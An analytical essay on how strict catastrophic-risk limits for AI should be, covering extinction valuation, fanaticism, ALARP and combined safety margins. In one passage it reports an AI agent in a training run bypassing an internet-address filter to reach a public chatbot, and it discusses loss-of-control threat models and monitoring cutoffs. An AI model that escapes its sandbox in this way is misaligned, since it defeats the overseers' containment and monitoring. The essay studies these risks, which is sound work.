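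The more likely we think extinction is in general, therefore, the less value we should place on preventing it from any one cause. Raising the estimate from 50 billion lives to 10¹⁶ requires believing that the danger will fall to almost nothing once humanity gets through the next few centuries. That may be true, but a limit based on such a distant forecast can be no more reliable than the forecast itself.

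If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it carries an infinite expected loss, so a 1 in a billion chance comes out exactly as bad as a 50% chance. A developer could halve the risk and the calculation would show no improvement. Treating the loss as infinite therefore makes the rule useless for comparing safer choices with more dangerous ones, rather than making the limit very strict.

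### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that expected losses can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in a future that warming may have ruined. An extra unit helps poor people more than rich ones. At a common estimate of risk aversion, it is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people with only 1% of theirs left.

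Next, Weitzman supposes that people don't know how widely future consumption could vary and have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. If they knew the spread exactly, a bell curve would make extreme outcomes vanishingly rare. Since the true spread may be larger than the data suggest, they have to average over many possible spreads. The average has a "fat tail", where probability falls much more slowly than in a bell curve as outcomes become more extreme. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount gets rid of it.

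The falling probability then competes with the rising value of consumption. Let y measure the size of a disaster, with consumption dropping to e⁻ʸ of today's level, and suppose that the probability falls with the tenth power of y. The contribution of each size of disaster is then proportional to

e²ʸ ÷ y¹⁰

This is about 0.05 when y is 10 and about 23,000 when y is 20, and it keeps growing from there. The total is infinite, as it would be for any other fixed power.

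However, when y is 10, people are living on 1/22,000 of what they consume now, which nobody could survive. Weitzman therefore sets a floor, below which everyone is dead. He derives it from a parameter, λ, that resembles the price economists put on a life but applies to civilization as a whole. At the same risk aversion, his equations imply that the share of consumption people would pay to remove a probability p of a life-ending catastrophe is

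λp ÷ (1 + λp)

In Weitzman's example, with a 0.5% probability and λ at 1,000, people would pay 83% of their consumption. If λ were 100, which is roughly how people value their own lives, they would pay 33%. If it were a million, they would pay 99.98%. In practice, the theorem means that the floor gets rid of the infinity, but the answer then depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

Weitzman says he doesn't know how much more caution the theorem justifies. In a reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technicalities. The simplest is that leaving out the worst outcomes because their probabilities are small and vague amounts to setting those probabilities to zero. That is a good reason to include them when estimating harm from AI. But once the estimate includes the fat tail, the tail gives no further reason to tighten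 the limit.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another economist who works on climate change, thinks the theorem needs very strong assumptions. People must regard the approach of zero consumption as infinitely bad, and the tail must be fat enough. In a simplified version that Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, works out, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if

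risk aversion ≥ k + 1

where a higher k means a thinner tail. He estimated k from the economic history of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods. For falls of at least about 15%, k was 4.2. For the few above 70% it was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. If k is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally show. Weitzman's example used 2.

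This is reasonable evidence about wars and depressions but poor evidence about extinction. A country that loses 70% of its output can still trade with its neighbors and receive aid from them. The data also can't include a disaster that left nobody to record it.

Nordhaus's objection to the other assumption is stronger. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, the world would have to spend nearly all its income to deflect an asteroid, even if the chance of a collision were 10 to the power of minus one million. Societies don't behave like this. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* notes that an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs has about a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting Earth each year, and that the US government was spending $4 million a year on tracking the threat. That may well be too little, but it would be hard to argue for spending nearly all of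 the country's income.

Nordhaus also suggests checking whether the best policy settles as the analysis includes rarer and worse events. Suppose a city plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and bans building within 100 meters of a fault. It then repeats the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then 10,000, and so on. If the distance stops growing, the city can use it. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 meters, there is no best policy for the analysis to find. A developer could test a limit on loss of control the same way, by adding rarer and worse scenarios to see whether the acceptable level of capability stops falling.

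Extreme outcomes matter to a decision only if the decision changes their probability. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to policy, however terrible they were. In the published version of his paper, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities people should consider when making political decisions.

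### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Philosophers debate a more general version of this dispute. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) imagines a donor choosing how to spend $2,000. Spending it on bed nets would certainly save one person from malaria. Spending it on research into an exotic form of matter would have perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value, and would even if the bed nets saved a billion people. "Fanaticism" is the view that, however small the chance of success, a large enough finite prize makes such a gamble better than the certain benefit.

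Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the view for losses, which is the version that matters for safety limits. On this version, for every bad outcome there is some disaster so extreme that even a tiny chance of it is worse. A fanatical regulator would accept a thousand certain deaths to avoid a 1 in 10²¹ chance of a large enough catastrophe.

Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to reject without accepting something else that seems absurd. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives him ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰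 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and he dies that night.

There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept the final ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. The second is to refuse some trade along the way, which they call timid because it means that no prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in probability. The third is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

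Timidity requires rejecting at least one change that is surely an improvement. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. It would surely be better if a success saved 10,000, even if one success in a hundred became a malfunction that saved only 999. Raising the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowering the 999 to 998 would be another improvement. After 1,000 such changes, a malfunction saves nobody, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, but a success saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people. Someone who says that the larger success can't justify this drop in probability has to reject one of the improvements.

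Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. They may also have to refuse to rank two options even when they know they would prefer the same one whatever else they learned. He doesn't trust the intuition against fanaticism, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

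Barrett replies in *In Defence of Moderation* that his objections to fanaticism grow stronger the more he reflects on it, so they are not just a first impression. Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with very plausible principles, such as the principle that preferences shouldn't be circular. Tarsney's later book, *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), defends a middle position, in which reasonable people may differ in how much weight they give long shots but may not go to either extreme. If that is right, no theory of rational choice will settle how low the limit on extinction risk should be, and people will have to choose within a range.

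This dispute has little bearing on whether AI developers should worry about extinction today. A 1% chance of extinction would mean an expected 80 million deaths among people alive now, and hardly anyone thinks that chance is small enough to ignore. The theories lead to different conclusions only when a developer says the probability is already tiny and asks whether it must go lower. By then, the chance of a mistake in the developer's safety argument is probably much larger than the claimed probability of extinction.

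### Ways out and the limits they imply

Some people avoid fanaticism by saying that losses have a maximum. If extinction can be no worse than a trillion deaths, a limit of 10 expected deaths a year allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100 billion. This gives a definite answer, but whoever chooses the maximum also determines the allowed probability. A maximum also means that a disaster near it could become ten times larger without becoming much worse. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of this for losses, since another year of misery doesn't seem any less bad just because many came before it.

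Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but developers could easily abuse this. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a billion, and a developer lists 1,000 routes to extinction, each with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. It could ignore them all, even though they add up to 1 in 10 million, or 800 expected deaths a year. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that applies the threshold to the total probability of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one. The developer would then have to count the 1 in 10 million. But if it reduced the total to 1 in 2 billion, extinction would count only as a tiebreaker, even for someone who thinks 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. A threshold therefore loosens the limit for the largest disasters, while people who cite unlimited loss want to tighten it.

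Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024). He thinks people may set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, since humans did without it for most of history. That is fair as a point about philosophy, but a company that may drop the calculation whenever it dislikes the result has no limit. The company would need to say beforehand what replaces the calculation.

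The usual replacement is a separate cap on the probability of extinction or of losing control. In 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI companies to prove that they could keep the yearly risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, which he said was in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues want developers to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI that matches people at everything ends with humanity losing control. They named it after Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb and would reportedly have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

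| Limit | Highest acceptable probability | Expected deaths, if everyone alive would die |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-harm rule with a limit of 10 | 1 in 800 million per year | 10 per year |
| Russell's cap | 1 in 100 million per year | 80 per year |
| Compton's cap | 3 in 1 million, once | 24,000 |

Russell's cap allows eight times as much expected harm as the illustrative limit, even if future people count for nothing, so it is less strict than it sounds. The comparison with reactors explains why. A reactor accident can't kill everyone, so a probability that is acceptable for reactors is far too high for extinction if both have to meet the same limit on expected harm. A better justification for Russell's number is that it happens to match the asteroid figure, so under his cap AI would add no more to the yearly risk of extinction than large asteroids already do. Compton's number reflects one man's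 judgment about a wartime weapon, and it gives little guidance about AI.

A cap has practical advantages. It stays finite whatever value people put on the future, and people who disagree about that value can still agree on the cap. But it ignores every disaster less severe than the one it covers, so it has to supplement a limit on expected harm rather than replace it.

An enormous possible loss may not be enough to make developers hold themselves to a strict cap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe would ruin both, whichever one caused it, so each rival counts the same loss whether it deploys first or waits, and the loss cancels out of its decision. In the model, a larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race, and even widens the range of conditions in which the rivals deploy at an expected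 loss. The result depends on the assumption that a rival will go ahead anyway. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals can agree to hold back before the race starts if the possible loss is larger than the advantage of being first.

### Other routes to extinction

Weitzman listed several dangers that might, at their worst, be as bad as runaway warming, including "runaway computer systems", biotechnology, pandemics and nuclear proliferation. Tan describes the possible loss from misaligned AI as unbounded, and thinks the same model may apply to synthetic biology with pandemic potential. If extinction is an unlimited loss, then the possible loss is unlimited for any pathogen or AI system that could cause it.

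An engineered pandemic is probably less likely to kill everyone than a loss of control over AI, because an AI system working toward human extinction could search for survivors on remote islands and a pathogen can't. But the harm estimate already includes this difference in probability. If the loss were infinite, even a hundredfold difference in probability wouldn't change the expected loss, because one-hundredth of infinity is still infinite.

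But most losses of control would fall far short of extinction. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates sudden from gradual loss of control, and distinguishes catastrophes, which might kill several million people, from existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, grade loss of control by its severity and duration. The mildest grade, "deviation", does limited harm. "Bounded" loss of control is serious, but people can still contain it, and only "strict" loss of control is permanent.

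Suppose a developer estimates the following yearly risks from its model.

| Grade | Probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bounded | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Strict, ending in extinction | 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 |

The total is 9.1, just within a limit of 10. If the developer decides that extinction is a thousand times worse than 8 billion deaths, the last row rises to 8,000 and puts the model far over the limit, but the other rows don't change. The value of the future is a reason to be stricter about a model that breaks out of a test environment and is shut down the next day only to the extent that such an incident makes extinction more likely.

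Strict loss of control also need not kill anyone, since people might live on under AI systems they could never remove. Chin's definition of existential risk would cover this if it destroyed humanity's long-term potential, but a cap on the probability of extinction would not. And if people lost control gradually over decades, the probability might not clearly exceed a yearly cap in any single year.

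### Extinction risk from waiting

Delay can have enormous stakes too. Weitzman asked how the fat tail of climate change compares with the fat tails of its proposed remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. For AI, the corresponding danger is delaying a system that would have helped people stop a pandemic or some other threat to everyone. Wilkinson's donor example adds a further problem, because someone who lets a tiny chance of infinite loss decide in favor of caution must also let a tiny chance of infinitely many happy lives count in favor of speed. The expected-value calculation then has infinities on both sides and gives no answer.

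When the possible loss is finite, comparing the risks is simple. Suppose that delaying a model for a year lowers the chance of extinction from AI by 1 in a million and raises the chance of extinction from everything else by 1 in 10 million. The delay is worthwhile because it lowers the total risk. This is true whether extinction would mean losing 8 billion lives or 10¹⁶, because the loss is the same on both sides and only the probabilities differ.

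The size of the future also limits how strict a cap can sensibly be. If humanity needs AI to achieve most of what it could in the next billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of that, which is as bad as a 1 in a billion chance of extinction. A stricter cap that takes an extra year to meet is therefore worth the wait only if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in a billion. The assumption about AI favors the case for speed. Even so, if the risk were anywhere near 1%, a year's delay that removed much of it would prevent a far larger expected loss than it caused.

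### How much stricter the limit could be

If a harm estimate already includes the value of the future, using that value to justify a stricter limit counts it twice. Many estimates leave it out because they count only people alive now. In those cases, adding it to the estimate is better than lowering the limit. This raises the estimate only for outcomes that would end the future, whereas a lower limit on the whole domain would also apply to mild and recoverable cases.

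Any such adjustment has to apply in the same proportion to a pathogen or a nuclear war that could end humanity. People who make it also have to accept conclusions they may not like. They should want governments to spend far more on asteroid defense, worry less about losses of control that people could reverse, and count the extinction risks that delaying AI leaves in place. A campaigner who calls the stakes infinite when arguing for a pause, but speculative when someone argues that AI could save humanity, is basing their position on something other than the stakes.

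Treating the loss as infinite also doesn't determine how large the difference between limits should be. It justifies either banning anything that might conceivably cause extinction, including much of biology as well as AI, or no particular limit. A finite loss does imply a size, but that size depends heavily on how long humanity is expected to last. Counting future people as well as those alive now makes the acceptable probability of extinction about six times lower if humanity faces a 20% risk every century, and 1.25 million times lower if it can expect to last a billion years. A developer could defend the sixfold reduction with modest assumptions, but the larger one depends on a forecast of safety that nobody can test.

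Because this choice affects the result so much, adjusting it is an unusually easy way to justify a conclusion reached on other grounds. Before testing a model, a developer should publish how many lives it counts as lost in an extinction, the background risk it assumes, and any probability below which it ignores a risk.

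## Should limits depend on how hard a risk is to reduce?

Software companies can often fix a security flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI system will keep accepting correction. These risks differ in tractability, which is how much people can reduce a risk with a given amount of money and effort. People draw three incompatible conclusions from this difference. Some think a risk that is hard to reduce deserves a looser limit, because meeting any limit takes more money and effort. Others think it deserves a stricter limit, because no safeguard will catch a failure. Others would keep the limit the same and vary only how much effort developers must make.

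### How Britain limits nuclear risk

In British nuclear regulation, the difficulty of reducing a risk affects how much effort the operator must make, but not the limit itself. According to Koessler and colleagues, a plant is unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, however much it would cost to reduce that risk. The plant is broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

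The word "grossly" makes this duty stronger than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The operator must add a safeguard if

cost of the safeguard < g × value of the harm it prevents

where g is 1 in ordinary cost-benefit analysis and higher under ALARP. Suppose g is 10 and preventing a death is worth $20 million, the price that California's law implies. A safeguard that prevents two expected deaths a year is then worth $40 million a year. Ordinary analysis would reject it at a cost of $100 million, but ALARP would require it at any cost below $400 million.

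The same duty can leave very different amounts of risk. In this invented example, each domain starts with 4 expected deaths a year, under a ceiling of 5.

| | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Best available safeguard | Removes 90% of the risk for $10 million a year | Removes half of the risk for $2 billion a year |
| Value of the deaths prevented | $72 million | $40 million |
| Cost divided by value | 0.14 | 50 |
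| Must the developer add it if g is 10? | Yes | No |
| Expected deaths that remain | 0.4 | 4 |

The remaining risk from loss of control is ten times as large, even though both domains have the same ceiling and the developer would have to pay the same amount to prevent a death in either. Unequal remaining risks therefore don't prove that the limits are unequal. Under a rival principle, developers should spend until the last dollar spent in each domain prevents the same number of deaths. This also leaves unequal risks, but it sets no ceiling.

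ALARP doesn't show where the upper limit should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that British criteria for transporting dangerous substances set the upper limit at 1 in 10,000 a year and the lower limit at 1 in a million. Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels set them at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The lower limit is a hundredth of the upper one in both countries, but the Swiss upper limit is 100,000 times lower than the British one. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits.

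### Counting costs when setting the limit

Koessler and colleagues describe a second way to account for costs, which is to set a looser limit in the first place if the risk is expensive to reduce. They make a similar point about benefits. Whoever sets the upper limit should always consider them. For example, a limit that no reactor could meet would amount to a ban on nuclear power, and a government should know that before choosing it. Regulators often say that no benefit can justify a risk above the upper limit, but this seems to apply to people using the limit rather than those setting it.

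This is a good reason to consider costs, but it leads to unequal limits only if someone sets the limit for each domain separately. A government that chooses one ceiling for all AI risks can allow for the general cost of safety by setting that ceiling higher. If it raises the ceiling only for loss of control, it exposes people to more danger from that risk because protecting them is expensive. In a public budget, the money might save more lives elsewhere, but a company that saves money on one safeguard has no duty to spend it on another.

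Regulators who consider the cost of reducing a risk can also double count. If no safeguard exists, the only way to reduce the risk is to withhold the model, so the cost is the benefit that people lose. For example, if a model is worth $300 million a year to society, withholding it costs society that same $300 million a year. A regulator who loosens the limit once for the model's value and again for the cost of complying has counted the $300 million twice.

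### One cheap safeguard and one missing safeguard

Suppose a model carries 10 expected deaths a year from cyberattacks and 10 from loss of control, and the usual limit is 5 for each. A cheap safeguard removes 90% of the cyber risk, but none exists for loss of control. The table compares the three views, using 12 as the looser limit and 2 as the stricter one. The last column shows the results if loss of control carried only 4 expected deaths a year.

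| Rule for loss of control | Cyber deaths allowed | If loss of control carries 10 | If loss of control carries 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser limit of 12 | 5 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Stricter limit of 2 | 5 | Halt | Halt |
| Same limit of 5, with ALARP in both domains | 1 | Halt | Go ahead |

Without ALARP, the developer could apply the cyber safeguard to only some users and stop once the risk fell to 5. ALARP requires the developer to reduce the risk to 1, because the full reduction is easy.

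The looser limit allows twice as many expected deaths as the common limit, solely because nobody has found a safeguard. The stricter limit and the common limit both stop the more dangerous model. They lead to different decisions only when the risk is between 2 and 5, so people who want developers to halt when a risk is clearly too high don't need a special limit for risks that are hard to reduce.

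Halting the model over loss of control also ends its cyber risk and any help it would have given people defending against cyberattacks. The regulator should count that lost help as a downside of halting.

### What a missing safeguard adds to the danger

The harm estimate already reflects most of the danger of having no safeguard to catch a failure. In the example, loss of control carries 10 expected deaths and cyberattack only 1 because only cyberattack has a safeguard. Setting a stricter limit for loss of control because it lacks a safeguard would count the missing safeguard twice.

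A risk estimate may still not account for the developer's ability to respond if the estimate proves too low. Suppose the most likely figure for both cyber and loss of control is 4 expected deaths a year, but there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 20. The developer has a safeguard in reserve for cyber that would cut the 20 to 2, and we assume it would notice the problem in time, but it has no safeguard in reserve for loss of control.

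Cyberattack: (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 2) = 3.8

Loss of control: (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 20) = 5.6

The two risks looked equal, but the one without a reserve is about 1.5 times as large and exceeds the ceiling of 5. A developer can correct the estimate for this and leave the limit unchanged. If it adjusts the limit instead, the example justifies making the limit about 1.5 times as strict, much less than the phrase "nothing will catch a failure" might suggest.

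### How hard each AI risk is to reduce

Many people besides a model's developer can reduce cyber risk. Software companies can write patches, their customers can install them, and both can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants governments and AI companies to use this time to give defenders advanced AI.

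OpenAI sells this AI and is arguing for a policy, and it doesn't measure defenders' advantage. It also lists old problems that AI won't necessarily solve, including weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Finding more flaws does little for a hospital that can't afford to install the patches. If the advantage is temporary, cyber risk may become harder to reduce once attackers have similar models.

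To reduce the risk of biological weapons, developers rely on controlling who can use a model and what it will answer. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of protection that it planned in 2024: access controls, filters that check requests and answers immediately, slower monitoring, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around the others. If each layer independently missed one attempt in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. Real layers aren't independent, since a request that gets past one filter may well get past a similar one. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can also screen orders and customers, which gives society another chance to stop an attacker.

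Developers describe fewer protections against loss of control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares companies' safety practices, notes that xAI added filters to its Grok 4 model specifically for biological and chemical weapons. xAI's framework listed only safety training and standing instructions to the model as protections against loss of control.

Stelling and colleagues found the same pattern across twelve companies. They scored each company's published measures against loss of control. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 30%. Scores for safeguards against misuse ranged from 10% to 40%.

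These scores are good evidence that companies have planned less for loss of control than for misuse, but weaker evidence that the risk is harder to reduce. They measure companies' public commitments, and a company can score low because it has neglected a problem it could have worked on. The better scores for misuse also don't show that safeguards against misuse work. No company proved that these safeguards or its security measures met its own standards.

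There are few measurements of how well the safeguards work. Astra had a high refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber tests, but that rate doesn't measure how many attacks the safeguard prevents. Anterola and colleagues say the evidence for their cyber estimates is weakest on how much the type of release changes the harm. Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into the ALARP formula for any of these domains, though cyber and biology at least have several safeguards to test.

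How hard a risk is to reduce also varies within a domain. Developers can fix a gap in a model's containment much more easily than they can ensure that the model won't look for gaps. A bank may patch a software flaw overnight, while a power company needs months to patch the same one. A limit based on a single label for the whole domain, such as "tractable", would therefore be too loose for some routes to harm and too strict for others.

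### What developers do when safeguards are missing

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at its High and Critical levels that "sufficiently" minimize the risk. It makes no exception for risks that are hard to reduce, which fits the view that the limit should stay the same. But the framework doesn't define "sufficiently" numerically, so OpenAI could accept more remaining risk where safeguards are poor without breaking its rule.

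Few companies clearly promise to pause development if they can't achieve the safeguards they need. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on how firmly they commit to this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt development but didn't address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

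Anthropic has since weakened its promise. According to GovAI, its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, which may matter in practice but doesn't limit what it can do.

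Anthropic's argument is about whether a pause by one company would make the world safer, and it applies to every domain. But a company that can build adequate safeguards never has to pause, so dropping the commitment to pause loosens limits most where safeguards don't exist. The result resembles a looser limit for risks that are hard to reduce, though Anthropic didn't defend it that way.

The timing also makes the change hard to judge. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This doesn't show that the threshold prompted the change, but a limit is not fixed in advance if the company can drop it as the danger gets closer. Some people had understood the pause as a firm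 promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top AI models after a safeguard failed. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. Instead, it found a gap in the filter that blocked internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

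OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming the fix and testing the system further. The pause ended on October 1. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

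The episode suggests that part of the loss-of-control problem is ordinary engineering, because OpenAI could find a specific gap and close it in days. Such repairs limit what a model can reach, but they don't change what it tries to do, and a more capable model may find a gap that the engineers missed. The pause is therefore good evidence that a company can halt for a repair it knows how to make, but much weaker evidence about whether a company would halt for years if nobody knew of a repair.

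In late September, OpenAI also proposed a broader rule that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would prefer this to be a safety case, a full argument backed by evidence, but admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The rule would make developers responsible for showing that safeguards exist, whichever risk those safeguards address.

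A halt can delay the research that would produce a missing safeguard. When OpenAI tightened security in August, it reported great cost and delays to its research, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new protected systems first. A rule that stops development could similarly make an exception for safety research, if researchers can do it without creating the danger they are studying.

### The reward for leaving a risk unsolved

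A looser limit for unsolved risks gives developers a reason not to solve them. The developer whose model carries 10 expected deaths from loss of control, for example, faces a limit of 12 as long as no safeguard exists. If it pays for research and finds one, the limit falls to 5 and it also has to pay for the safeguard, so it would have been better off not looking. Under a common limit of 5, the same discovery would allow it to release a model that it otherwise couldn't. Koessler and colleagues make a related argument for risk thresholds, which is that companies have a continuing reason to invent cheaper and better safeguards if regulators set a limit but leave the method to them.

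ALARP has a milder version of the problem. A developer whose risk is below the ceiling has no duty to install a safeguard that nobody has invented. Inventing a cheap one would create that duty, which gives the developer a reason not to look for one. Regulators can reduce this incentive by treating research as one of the measures a developer must take. Suppose a $50 million project has a 20% chance of producing a very cheap safeguard that would prevent three deaths a year for five years. On average the project prevents three deaths, valued at $20 million each, so its $60 million benefit passes even an ordinary cost-benefit test.

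A stricter limit gives developers a stronger reason to look for safeguards, but only if they think they can meet it. A company that sees no way to meet the limit may gain more by arguing for a lower risk estimate than by researching safeguards.

### Applying the same standard to every risk

Anyone who favors looser limits for risks that are expensive to reduce must accept them for all such risks, not only for loss of control. Old hospital computers that nobody can patch are expensive to protect, so by the same reasoning the limit on cyberattacks against hospitals should be looser too. People who favor stricter limits where safeguards are missing would have to tighten that limit, and to relax the limit on loss of control once a good safeguard arrived. A company that cites the high cost of safeguards must also accept new duties when the cost falls, as ALARP automatically requires.

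If limits are looser for risks that are harder to reduce, it is also unclear how loose they should be. If a limit rises with the cost of compliance and no safeguard exists at any price, the limit is bounded only by the value of the model, so a sufficiently profitable model could carry almost any risk. Under ALARP, the ceiling on risk stays fixed, and the formula determines how much a developer must spend to reduce risk further below it.

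That answer still depends on g, which someone has to choose. A high g can be justified where a developer imposes risks on people who get little in return, but that reason applies equally to every AI risk domain. A developer that uses a g of 10 for cyber and 2 for loss of control gives a death from loss of control one-fifth the weight of a death from cyber, even though the two ceilings are the same.

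## How should several reasons be combined, and who should decide?

A developer often has more than one reason for a stricter limit. For example, a loss of control over AI could be permanent, could be worse than any past disaster, and has an unknown probability. If the developer started with a limit of 10 expected deaths a year and made it ten times stricter for each reason, the limit would fall to 0.01. That thousandfold cut would be right only if the three reasons were independent and their effects multiplied.

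### Why margins can't simply be multiplied

All three reasons may rest on the single fact that humanity might not recover. Damage that nobody can repair is permanent, and it is unusually severe because it harms later generations as well as the people who die at the time. Its probability is hard to estimate partly because no society has been through such a disaster and left a record of it. If this fact justifies one tenfold margin, using it to justify two more counts it three times.

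Reasons that rest on different facts may still have effects that add instead of multiplying. A tenfold margin for an omitted harm implies that the harm is nine times as large as the deaths already counted. If permanence and severity each stand for a different omitted harm of that size, the total is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 times the original estimate, not the 100 times given by multiplying the two margins. A margin for ambiguity does multiply this total, because it applies to the probability.

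| How the three tenfold margins are related | Combined margin | Limit (expected deaths per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All rest on one fact | 10 | 1 |
| Two separate omitted harms and a separate doubt about probability | 190 | 0.05 |
| Multiplied without checking | 1,000 | 0.01 |

A developer can find overlaps by supposing that the fact the reasons share is false and checking which reasons still hold. For example, if humanity could recover within ten years, permanence would no longer be a reason for stricter limits, and severity would be a weaker one. The probability would still be largely unknown, so part of the margin added for ambiguity would still be justified.

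### How small cautions compound

Caution can also build up inside a harm estimate, where it is harder to see. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks from chemicals. The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, that some people spent their whole lives outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive animals tested. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors double each one, they overestimate the risk by a factor of 32.

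Risk analysts often describe an uncertain factor with a log-normal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be ten times higher than the middle estimate as ten times lower. Suppose three independent factors have log-normal distributions with equal spread, and an assessor sets each at its 95th percentile, leaving a 5% chance that the true value is higher. For n such factors,

z for the product = √n × z for each factor

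where z is the number of standard deviations above the middle on a logarithmic scale. The 95th percentile has a z of 1.645, so the product of three factors has a z of about 2.85. That is near the 99.8th percentile, and the chance that the estimate is too low is about 1 in 460. With six factors, it would be about 1 in 36,000. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls this effect "creeping safety".

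Some critics of cautious estimates have exaggerated how cautious the combined estimate is. They multiply together the 5% chances that each factor is too low, which for three factors gives a 1 in 8,000 chance that the whole estimate is too low. Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, points out that this counts only the cases where every factor is too low. The whole estimate can also be too low because one factor is far too low.

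### How uneven caution misdirects protection

Assessors who exaggerate risks can rank them wrongly unless they exaggerate them all equally. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who bans B may increase the total risk, especially if people use A instead.

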